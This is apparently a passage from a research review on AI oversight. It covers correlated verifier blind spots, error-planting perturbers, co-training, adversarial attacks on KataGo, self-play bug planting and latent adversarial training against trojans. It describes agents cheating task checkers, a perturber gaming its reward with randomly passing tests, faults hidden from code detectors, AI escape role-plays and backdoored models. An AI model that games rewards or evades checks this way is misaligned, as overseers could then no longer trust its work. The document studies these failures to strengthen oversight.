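A perturber that matches the overseen model's understanding may also have the same misunderstandings. If the overseen model wrongly treats a theorem as having no exceptions, a copy of it is unlikely to plant the error of ignoring an exception. A similar verifier may then accept that error when the overseen model makes it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simple measure of similarity takes the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that is possible:

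$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking the models' confidence into account.

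Nine models judged answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

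A verifier from another company may not solve the problem. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results come from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and they don't establish that similarity causes the lenient marks.

Models also show this bias when they judge their own mistakes without knowing whose they are. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

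Repeated checks do little against such errors. Suppose a verifier always misses the same 20% of errors and has a 10% chance of missing each of the others on any check, so a single check misses 28% overall. After five checks, about 20% of errors survive. If each check instead had an independent 28% chance of missing any error, only about 0.2% would survive. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) generalizes this argument and concludes that developers must measure a verifier's blind spots on the overseen model's own errors, since a verifier can do well on synthetic errors and still miss the model's own.

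### Capability and the difficulty of planted errors

Zhou and colleagues showed that more capable models make natural errors that are harder to find. They also found that a better verifier helped little when it checked a strong model's work. In that case, GPT-4o was hardly more useful for filtering out wrong solutions than the small Qwen2.5-7B. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern on difficult open-ended mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the other two models, which were stronger.

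Planted errors can give a different result. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), models of varying capability hid faults in programs and other models looked for them. A fault was valid only if the program still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input chosen by the planting model. Stronger models produced more valid faults, but these were no more likely to escape detection. The planting models followed a prompt and were not trained against the detectors, and many of the faults were obvious to people. A stronger perturber may therefore produce more valid faults, but not ones that are harder to detect, unless training also rewards difficulty, as it did for the sneaky prover.

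A newer test also suggests that a capable model does not automatically deceive a weaker one. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and argued for wrong ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with no special training, accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. That difference is small enough to be chance. A prover trained against Haiku might find much better arguments.

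Neither experiment shows which errors are best for training. To find out, researchers could train copies of one verifier on errors from perturbers of different strengths, then test all the copies on the natural errors of a model stronger than all the perturbers.

### When the next model is stronger again

Developers could hand the perturber's job to each new model in turn, but the verifier would have to keep up as well. Engels and colleagues estimate how well a chain of overseers might do, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. They gave models separate ratings as overseers and as adversaries, on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer with rating *E*<sub>G</sub> beats an adversary with rating *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

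$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance to 24% per step, but both steps have to succeed, which happens only 6% of the time. Splitting the gap helps when overseeing is the easier role. If overseers have a 400-point advantage over adversaries of equal general capability, a single step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time.

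Engels and colleagues fitted this model to four games and chose the best number of steps for each. Across a gap of 400 points in general capability, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success |
| --- | --- |
| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

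The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four estimates assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The overseers were ordinary models following prompts, so a verifier with special training might do better.

The gap can also widen within a single training run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in reinforcement learning, points out that nearly all the error rates it collects come from fixed sets of answers, while a model in training keeps changing what it writes.

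### A weaker perturber for a stronger verifier

The opposite arrangement, in which the weaker model plants the errors, relies on errors being easier to plant than to find. A weak model can spoil an expert's proof even if it could never have written the proof itself. In one informal experiment, GPT-4.1 planted subtle mistakes in 2,000 proofs from a public collection, and the researcher trained o4-mini, which is better at mathematics, to detect such mistakes. The researcher then had o4-mini grade other models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its total scores differed from expert graders' scores by an average of 5.9 points out of 42, a 46% smaller error than before training.

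Training on errors from a weaker model apparently helped o4-mini judge natural errors by capable models. But this result justifies little more than a larger experiment, because the competition had only six problems, three other models improved little or not at all after similar training, and o4-mini still graded stronger models' solutions less accurately.

A weaker model might contribute something new. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones in 180 runs, and the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. Those runs used labels instead of planted errors, but a perturber with different blind spots could be useful for the same reason.

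In a larger experiment, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a weaker adversary can prepare a defence against stronger ones. The defence is a program that checks whether an AI agent has completed a task. The model GPT-5.6-Luna searched for ways to get full marks without doing the work, and the researchers' system repaired the checker after each success. To offset Luna's weakness, the researchers let it read the checker's code.

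On 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5 initially cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts. Moving the checker out of the agent's reach cut that rate to 30.1%, and the rounds of attack and repair cut it further to 12.1%. Honest solutions passed almost as often as before. When Opus 5 could also read the checker's code, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%, so Luna had left many weaknesses for a stronger model to find.

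## Perturber and verifier trained against each other in mathematics and Go

Co-training could get past the imagination ceiling without a stronger perturber, because the reward for fooling the verifier may lead the perturber to errors it would not have planted at first. The prover-verifier game used this idea but provided little evidence about natural errors.

### A game with five kinds of error

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) played a similar game with mathematics problems and did test the verifier on natural errors. Both players started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The perturber receives a problem and the first part of a correct solution. It picks one of five types of error, then rewrites the last step of that part to contain it. The types are a logical error, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, and a wrong approach. The list still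 leaves the perturber a lot of freedom, since many mistakes in mathematics are logical errors of some sort. The verifier then judges whether the last step is right. Its job is easier than in the coat example because it is told which step to check.

To check that the altered step harms the solution, a language model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do.

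This check needs no human judge, but it measures whether a step harms the solution rather than whether the step is wrong. A valid step that leads the solver into a dead end could count as an error, while a false step that the solver sometimes notices and repairs does not count. The check also can't confirm errors in problems that the solver can't already solve.

If the verifier catches a confirmed error, it earns 1 point and the perturber loses 1; if it misses the error, the scores are reversed. The verifier also judges unaltered steps and loses points for false alarms. The perturber loses a point for any edit that fails the check. Before the game, 21.5% of its edits passed the check, and after two rounds 33.6% did. When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty by leaving the failed edits out of the perturber's training, only 12.1% passed.

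### What the verifier gained on natural errors

The verifier's accuracy on 3,400 steps from ProcessBench, half of them natural errors, rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.8% without any special training, so more than half of the total improvement came before the game began.

That earlier improvement came from natural errors. Both players first trained on data based on PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people had judged individual steps of model-written solutions. GPT-4 explained how to turn a correct step into a wrong step that a model had actually written, and the perturber learned to imitate about 13,000 of these explanations. The verifier learned from 21,800 critiques that agreed with the human judgments. The perturber therefore had examples of real mistakes to learn from, and the experiment can't show what the two players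 would have found without this initial training.

The order of training also limits what the results show about co-training. In the first round, the verifier trained on errors from a perturber that had not yet learned from the game, so the rise of 6 percentage points did not require a co-trained perturber. The training did, however, concentrate on errors that the verifier sometimes missed. Only the second round used errors from an improved perturber, and it added 0.9 points on ProcessBench and 3.0 and 1.7 points on two other collections of natural errors. The verifier also had about twice as much training data by then, which could explain some of these gains.

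The game did produce a verifier that could help a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The verifier checked each step as the model wrote it and, when it flagged a step as wrong, made the model try again up to five times. This raised the model's score on 500 competition problems from 78.0% to 83.0%. Taking the most common answer from five independent attempts, without a verifier, gave 82.0%.

### A better average with more missed errors

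The hardest test used DeltaBench, a collection of solutions by models that reason at great length, such as DeepSeek's R1. Chen and colleagues had trained the verifier only on short solutions. Its average score on DeltaBench rose, but it caught fewer errors:

| Stage of training | Errors caught | Correct steps accepted | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the game | 64.0% | 45.9% | 54.9% |
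| After one round | 49.3% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| After two rounds | 52.8% | 68.2% | 60.5% |

The average is the mean of the other two figures. Given 100 faulty and 100 correct steps, the original verifier would catch 64 errors and raise 54 false alarms. The final one would catch 53 errors and raise 32 false alarms. The average rises because the drop in false alarms is larger than the drop in errors caught.

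The final verifier is better at telling right steps from wrong ones here. If a developer also flagged, at random, just under a third of the steps it accepts, false alarms would return to 54% and 68% of the errors would be caught, compared with 64% at the start. But as trained, the verifier's miss rate on these natural errors had risen from 36% to 47%. The imagination ceiling concerns the miss rate, so anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly think the problem was shrinking.

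A different threshold might solve this, but choosing one is difficult because how readily the verifier accepted steps depended on the material. After the first round, it caught more errors in PRM800K (86.1%, up from 74.2%) and accepted fewer correct steps. On DeltaBench, the same round made it accept steps more readily. A developer who adjusted the threshold on familiar solutions could therefore make the verifier worse on unfamiliar ones.

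### When the perturber falls behind

The second round failed at first. After one round of training, the perturber fooled the improved verifier with only 13.2% of its confirmed errors. When Chen and colleagues combined data from this match with the first round's data, the resulting verifier scored 72.0% on ProcessBench, down from 76.8%. They suspect overfitting, and compare the lopsided match to playing chess against an opponent too weak to learn from.

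They solved this by matching the improved perturber with the verifier from before the game, which the perturber fooled 32.5% of the time. They then trained that older verifier on the data from both rounds, and it reached 77.7%.

The perturber had few errors left that could fool the better verifier, so Chen and colleagues used a worse verifier to collect the data. This rescued the training but didn't expand the range of errors the perturber could plant, because the same perturber planted the errors in both versions of the round. After its own second round of training, the perturber fooled the original verifier 30.3% of the time, no more often than before. A perturber in this position has reached something like the imagination ceiling, even though its reward favours errors that the verifier misses. Two rounds with small models aren't enough to tell whether more rounds or a more capable perturber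 would produce better results.

### Hide and seek

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* examines how co-training changes the planted errors. One small model, Qwen3-4B, plays both perturber and verifier under different instructions. To measure how hard its planted errors were, the researchers had five language models diagnose and correct them, and counted how often the corrected answer was still wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, this happened 56% of the time with co-training, compared with 39% when the perturber trained against a fixed model that rates answers and 27% when it trained without an opponent.

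About 95% of the errors the perturber planted against the fixed rater contained an obvious giveaway, because the rater tended to give high scores to solutions that admitted a mistake or started correctly and then went wrong. The perturber had exploited a weakness specific to that rater. Against an opponent that kept learning, 92.6% of the perturber's solutions avoided both such giveaways and the crude trick of attaching a wrong answer to correct reasoning.

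A failed correction is only an indirect sign that an error is hard to find, since a model may find the error and still be unable to fix it. The diagnosing model also receives the right answer to each problem, which a verifier would not have when checking work on an unsolved problem.

In the game's main result, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, corrected 70% of the errors with the trained model's diagnoses and 53% with its own. But a diagnosis written with the right answer in view can help by revealing part of that answer. When GPT-4o compared the two models' diagnoses on 94 problems, it judged 66 to be ties. All the errors came from the game's own perturber, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training helps with natural errors.

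### What an equilibrium guarantees

Co-training searches for the verifier's weak spots, but only among the errors the perturber can reach, because an error it never tries can't earn a reward. The perturber can still move beyond its early edits in small steps, when the reward for an edit that occasionally works leads it to try similar ones.

A made-up game shows what can happen to errors the perturber can't plant. Suppose there are three kinds of error, A, B and C, and the perturber can plant only A and B. The verifier divides a fixed amount of attention among all three and catches each kind with a probability equal to that kind's share of the attention.

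If the verifier gave more attention to A than to B, the perturber would plant only B. The game reaches equilibrium when the verifier splits its attention equally between A and B and the perturber plants each half the time, because neither can then do better by changing its strategy. The verifier catches half of the A errors, half of the B errors and none of the C errors. Giving any attention to C would lower its score. If the perturber could also plant C, the verifier would catch a third of each kind.

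Even with unlimited attention, the verifier could catch every A and B error and still miss every C error at equilibrium. So an equilibrium, where neither player can improve, doesn't guarantee that the verifier will catch errors that neither player produces. CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so it may have behaved like the verifier with limited attention.

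An appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable bug planter has winning strategies that teach the repairer nothing useful. By contrast, it argues that enough self-play in Go and chess should explore the game thoroughly and reach superhuman skill.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a good test of how training a perturber and a verifier against each other works in the long run, because Go programs have played enormous numbers of games against themselves. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly from games against itself and plays far better than any human. KataGo corresponds to the verifier, and a position it misjudges corresponds to an error the verifier misses.

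Go has two advantages over planted errors. The rules decide who has won, so nobody needs to check whether a mistake is real. Both players can also make any legal move, so an equilibrium in Go would protect a program against every opponent, including ones it had never played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium, but they show that KataGo was far from one.

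The researchers trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary started with random settings and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead.

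The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a fixed rule, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the training and got a new adversary that leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

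This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches. This is more search than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Apart from this attack, the adversary plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs. Its attack did not work better when it searched further ahead. Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people who learned the attack have beaten both.

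### Defences that beat only the attacks they knew

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

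Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. They beat all three defences:

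| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of co-training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of co-training | Fresh cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
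| Nine rounds of co-training | Fresh cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds are the closest parallel to a verifier's co-training. By the end, the program beat all the earlier adversaries and lost only a few percent of games to those it had trained against. Testing it on those opponents would have made the weakness seem nearly gone. But the fresh adversary, which had not taken part in the series, found another cyclic attack using less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. The versions of this attack look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against.

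The training did make attacks harder, though not impossible. The fresh adversary's win rate fell sharply when the program searched more, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to greater search against the undefended KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit institute FAR.AI, reports that the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

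In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back at once, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network probably hasn't learned that the rule occasionally matters, because similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games and almost always harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes.

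The developer explains the cyclic attacks in a similar way. Self-play explores normal positions well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns about other large groups does not carry over to them well enough. Rings can vary in size, interior and surrounding stones, which creates a huge number of cases. An adversary probably finds one or two that work and then gains little by searching for more.

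A perturber in co-training has the same weakness. If its reward depends only on beating the verifier, it can keep using one successful family of errors until the verifier learns to catch it, so many rounds may explore only a small part of what it could plant. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied collection of attacks, or maintaining a population of strategies, but they tested neither idea. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so a larger collection would require ways to find attacks with less computation.

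### Training against the target

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Strong players were unlikely to find them through good play, which rarely leads to such positions. The adversary found them because its training rewarded whatever beat KataGo.

Two human results show the difference. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had studied the program for months and won the deciding game with calm territorial play. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert but not the world's best player, had earlier learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and also beat it after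 giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin faced a newer version of KataGo, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving nine is very large.

This weakens the objection that a perturber must be as capable as the overseen model. A much weaker perturber may find errors that fool the verifier if it can make enough attempts and get reliable feedback on each. It can have both in mathematics with known answers, but not in research that nobody knows how to check.

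The Go results apply most directly to an overseen model trained to get a verifier's approval. Like the fresh adversary, such a model can adapt to the verifier after the verifier's own training has stopped, so it may find weaknesses that no earlier perturber exploited. The results are less relevant to unintentional errors, and a perturber that specialises in the verifier's weaknesses may plant few errors that resemble them.

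## Bugs made by deletion and from project history in Self-play SWE-RL

A model that plants errors might get past the limits of what it can invent by using errors it did not design. It could delete code without working out what will break, restore an old version that contains somebody else's bug, or reuse its own failed attempts at a task. Wei, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried all three in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One language model plants bugs in real software projects and learns to repair them, so the results concern repair, not detection.

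### How the model plants a bug

The model is a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model, taken before its reinforcement learning stage. For each project it gets only the code and the software needed to run it. As perturber, the model finds the tests and works out how to run them, changes the code so that some fail, and then deletes or weakens some of those failing tests to hide the bug. As repairer, it gets the altered project and the removed tests, and has to make the code pass them.

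Every bug goes through automatic checks. Tests that used to pass must now fail, and weakening the tests must hide at least some of the failures. To check that every altered file contributes to the bug, the system also restores the files one at a time, and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass.

Like BugPilot, Self-play SWE-RL doesn't use bugs that the project's tests miss, however harmful they would be. The repairer also sees the tests it has to pass, so it could learn to pass them without fixing the bug. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not observe it.

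The perturber's reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed, typically out of eight:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At *s* = 0.2 the perturber earns 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and at *s* = 0.8 it earns 1 − 1.44 = −0.44. Hard bugs pay best, but aiming for nearly impossible ones is risky, because they will often survive all eight attempts and earn −0.8. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average reward for a valid bug works out as

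$$R(p)=1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

The last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, multiplied by the 1.8 points that the perturber then loses. The perturber averages −0.28 for a bug that the repairer fixes 5% of the time. Its average is highest, at about 0.37, for bugs that the repairer fixes roughly a quarter of the time.

### Deleting code and undoing fixes

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of instructing the perturber. When asked simply for bugs, it made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these helped least. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable worked better. The best results came from mixing deletion with instructions to search the project's history for past fixes and improvements and undo some of them. All three versions improved the model, and Wei and colleagues call the differences subtle.

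The one-line changes may result from the prompt, as in BugPilot, rather than from a limit on the bugs the model can imagine. The deletion prompt asked for complex bugs and the history prompt for realistic ones, while the plain prompt asked for neither. No version asked the model to invent complex bugs of its own. So the comparison can't show whether deletion and history supplied bugs the model could not have designed, or whether their prompts just asked for more.

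Deletion at least lets a model create a bug without designing it. Suppose an online shop's code converts all prices to euros before adding them up. A model can delete the conversion without knowing what will go wrong, and the code will still run but charge the wrong total for any order that mixes currencies.

The errors made this way are all omissions, though, and the repairer mostly has to rebuild what is missing. Wei and colleagues concede that real bugs are seldom like this. Some natural errors are smaller omissions. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the bugs in their repair benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's errors leaned towards missed special cases, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's leaned towards wrong types and misused library functions, which deletion is unlikely to reproduce. A verifier trained mainly on deletions might get good at noticing missing code but remain poor at judging the code that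 is present.

Project history is a better source of natural errors. When the model undoes a bug fix, it restores a mistake that a programmer made while trying to write correct code. The model only has to find the fix and reverse it, so it can plant a mistake it might never have thought of. This is a clear exception to premise 1, the claim that a perturber plants only errors it can conceive of. Programmers also often add a test when they fix a bug, so a project's current tests may catch an old bug that earlier tests missed.

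But a project's history contains only the mistakes that past developers made and somebody noticed. If a more capable model makes new kinds of error, they won't be in older projects' histories. The prompt also suggested undoing new features and optimisations. Code that lacks a later feature fails the later tests without being wrong, so a developer training a verifier would have to separate these cases from real bugs.

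### Bugs from failed repairs

When an attempted repair fails, the system can present the resulting code as a new bug, which the model then tries to repair from a fresh start. In the online shop, the model might put the currency conversion back but apply it twice to discounted items, an error that nobody planted. Wei and colleagues call such cases higher-order bugs and compare them to the bugs that developers write unintentionally.

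Second-order bugs are natural errors in the same sense as BugPilot's accidental ones, and the supply lasts as long as the model fails at some repairs. But if a failed repair only leaves part of the original bug in place, the error is still a planted one. Wei and colleagues stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. They don't compare training with and without second-order bugs, so it is unclear how much these contributed.

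### What the training improved

The training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public problems. Both contain real problems described in ordinary language, whereas the model had trained only on bugs specified by tests. Throughout training, it also scored higher than a copy trained on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

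This is good evidence that training on planted bugs can help a model repair natural ones, but it doesn't show that the training would help a verifier detect them. Training also became unstable and the model produced gibberish, so nobody knows how far the gains would have continued.

Rewarding the perturber for difficulty made very little difference. Results were almost as good in a run where it earned 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that did not, regardless of how hard the bug was to repair. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single number from a few attempts gives the perturber too little information about what made a bug hard. Changing where the bugs came from had a larger effect than changing the reward, which is discouraging for co-training.

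A steady supply of new bugs seemed to help, since a model that only practised repairing bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one that kept planting its own. Planting is also useful practice, because the model has to find out what the tests cover and how the code works. But a model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them.

### The case for outside material

Wei and colleagues defend a version of the imagination ceiling. They argue that a system that trains by self-play, inventing and solving its own problems with almost no outside data, can't acquire knowledge beyond the fixed rules of its environment and what the model already knows. In their example, a person who learns only by typing commands into Python could master every detail of the language but would never learn what programmers have built into real projects, because the rules of Python don't imply it.

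The argument allows for discovery, since rules can have consequences nobody has worked out. Without studying human games, the adversary that beat KataGo found attacks that people didn't know about. A perturber that can run tests may likewise find new ways to make them fail. But it still needs outside examples to keep its bugs realistic, as the drift in Choi and colleagues' self-play showed.

Wei and colleagues also tried training on just 23 projects drawn from the two benchmarks, using versions that predated the test problems. The results were no better than with a larger number of unrelated projects, even though the model was tested on the same projects it had trained on. They suspect that 23 projects offered too little variety.

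Choi and colleagues varied the reference bugs they used to keep their own perturber realistic. With ordinary self-play and no reference bugs, the repairer fixed 8.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's natural errors. This rose to 11.8% with reference bugs written by people, 13.4% with reference bugs involving only language models, and 21.3% with a mixture. On bugs planted by people, the human references gave the best result, at 67.5%, compared with 65.0% for the mixture. Each source had only 127 test bugs, so the smaller differences amount to a few bugs. Still, outside material evidently influences which errors the model learns to repair, so any gap in it is likely to affect the result.

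Choi and colleagues also object that restricting a perturber to deletion or project history limits the variety and number of bugs. The newer *SWE-growth* (2026) is less restrictive. It trains its perturber on real, resolved issues in several programming languages. The perturber then gets a repaired project and the original issue's description, and writes its own bug. It can invent the details, but the bug's subject still comes from a reported problem.

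### How a perturber could win without teaching anything

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues consider how a very capable perturber would maximise its reward. If it controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. The perturber would then receive a reward of about 0.37 per bug, the maximum of the formula above, however good the repairer became.

Banning randomness wouldn't solve this. The perturber could write a test that calculates a number from the text of the submitted code and passes only if the number falls in a certain range. Each attempted repair has slightly different text, so the outcome would be effectively random. A special case for the original code would let that code pass every time, as the checks require. If the perturber can't change the tests, it can hide a randomly failing function in the project and scramble the rest of the code until the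 repairer can't find the function. The repairer's best response would then be to change nothing.

A perturber with fewer options could still settle on one kind of problem and adjust its difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the perturber makes the numbers longer as the repairer improves, keeping the success rate at its target. In software, it could keep hiding the same type of bug in increasingly confusing code. KataGo's adversary also relied on one family of attacks, but the defender could learn to beat each version. Because this perturber can always make the next problem a little harder, it has no incentive to try another kind.

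These strategies are theoretical, and a perturber that doesn't understand how its reward works may never find them. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the bugs on large and varied collections of real code and not letting the perturber drift far from its original instructions. A perturber that stays close to its instructions is unlikely to exploit the reward, but it is also less likely to find errors that the instructions' writers had not thought of.

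### Disturbing a model from the inside

All of these methods produce an error that somebody could read. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, try to prepare a model for failures that nobody can write down. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Ordinary adversarial training looks for an input that makes the model fail. Latent adversarial training instead changes the activations partway through, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

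$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the part of the network before the change, *g* is the part after it, *x* is an input, and *y* is the right answer. The adversary picks the change δ, of size at most ε, that makes the loss *L* as large as possible, and training adjusts the network's settings θ to make that loss small.

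The hope is that a small change to the activations can trigger a failure even when the input that would trigger it is very hard to find. In the earlier example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, an adversary that works on inputs has to factor the number, while one that works on activations only has to put the network into the state that those factors would cause. It can search for that state by calculation, without any information about what the state means.

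To test this, Casper and colleagues implanted *trojans*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They then trained the models further on clean data without the triggers. They also tested the models against kinds of attack that were absent from training. On a measure that combines robustness with ordinary accuracy, an image classifier gained 68% more from latent than from ordinary adversarial training, both against new attacks and against trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. When the trigger was a natural feature, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training, which used small changes to the pixels, usually made the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. CriticGPT's omissions raise a similar worry, that practice on one set of errors may have made the model worse on others.

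The experiment closest to a verifier used Ziegler's data on injuries in stories. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to flag injuries and tested it on attacks that people had written for Ziegler's project. Latent training beat ordinary adversarial training by only about 1%. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a text-generating model, latent training was better at removing trojans with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings made a trojan harder to remove.

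The method's results also depend on which layer the adversary changes. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one by comparing ordinary accuracy and robustness. Developers can't make that comparison for a failure nobody has foreseen, so they would have to hope that a layer that works against known failures also works against unknown ones.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got stronger results by giving the adversary a target. The adversary looks for a change that produces a specified kind of bad behaviour, rather than any change that spoils the answer. This largely removed trojans from five language models without knowledge of the triggers, while the same training without the adversary mostly failed. But developers need to know roughly what the bad behaviour is. Without a target,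 the method did about as well against some attempts to get harmful answers and much worse against others. The imagination ceiling is about cases where nobody can name the target.

Implanted trojans may also be a poor substitute for failures that arise on their own. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that whether training removes a trojan depends on the model and on details of how the researchers implanted it. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the study the post re-examined.

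Later tests found side effects. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that the training concentrated a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests in fewer directions of its activations, which made refusal easier to switch off for an attacker with access to the activations. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama 2 model that, after latent adversarial training, resisted almost every attack but complied with only 13% of harmless requests, down from 78%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 96% compliance for their version of Llama 2, on a different set of harmless requests.

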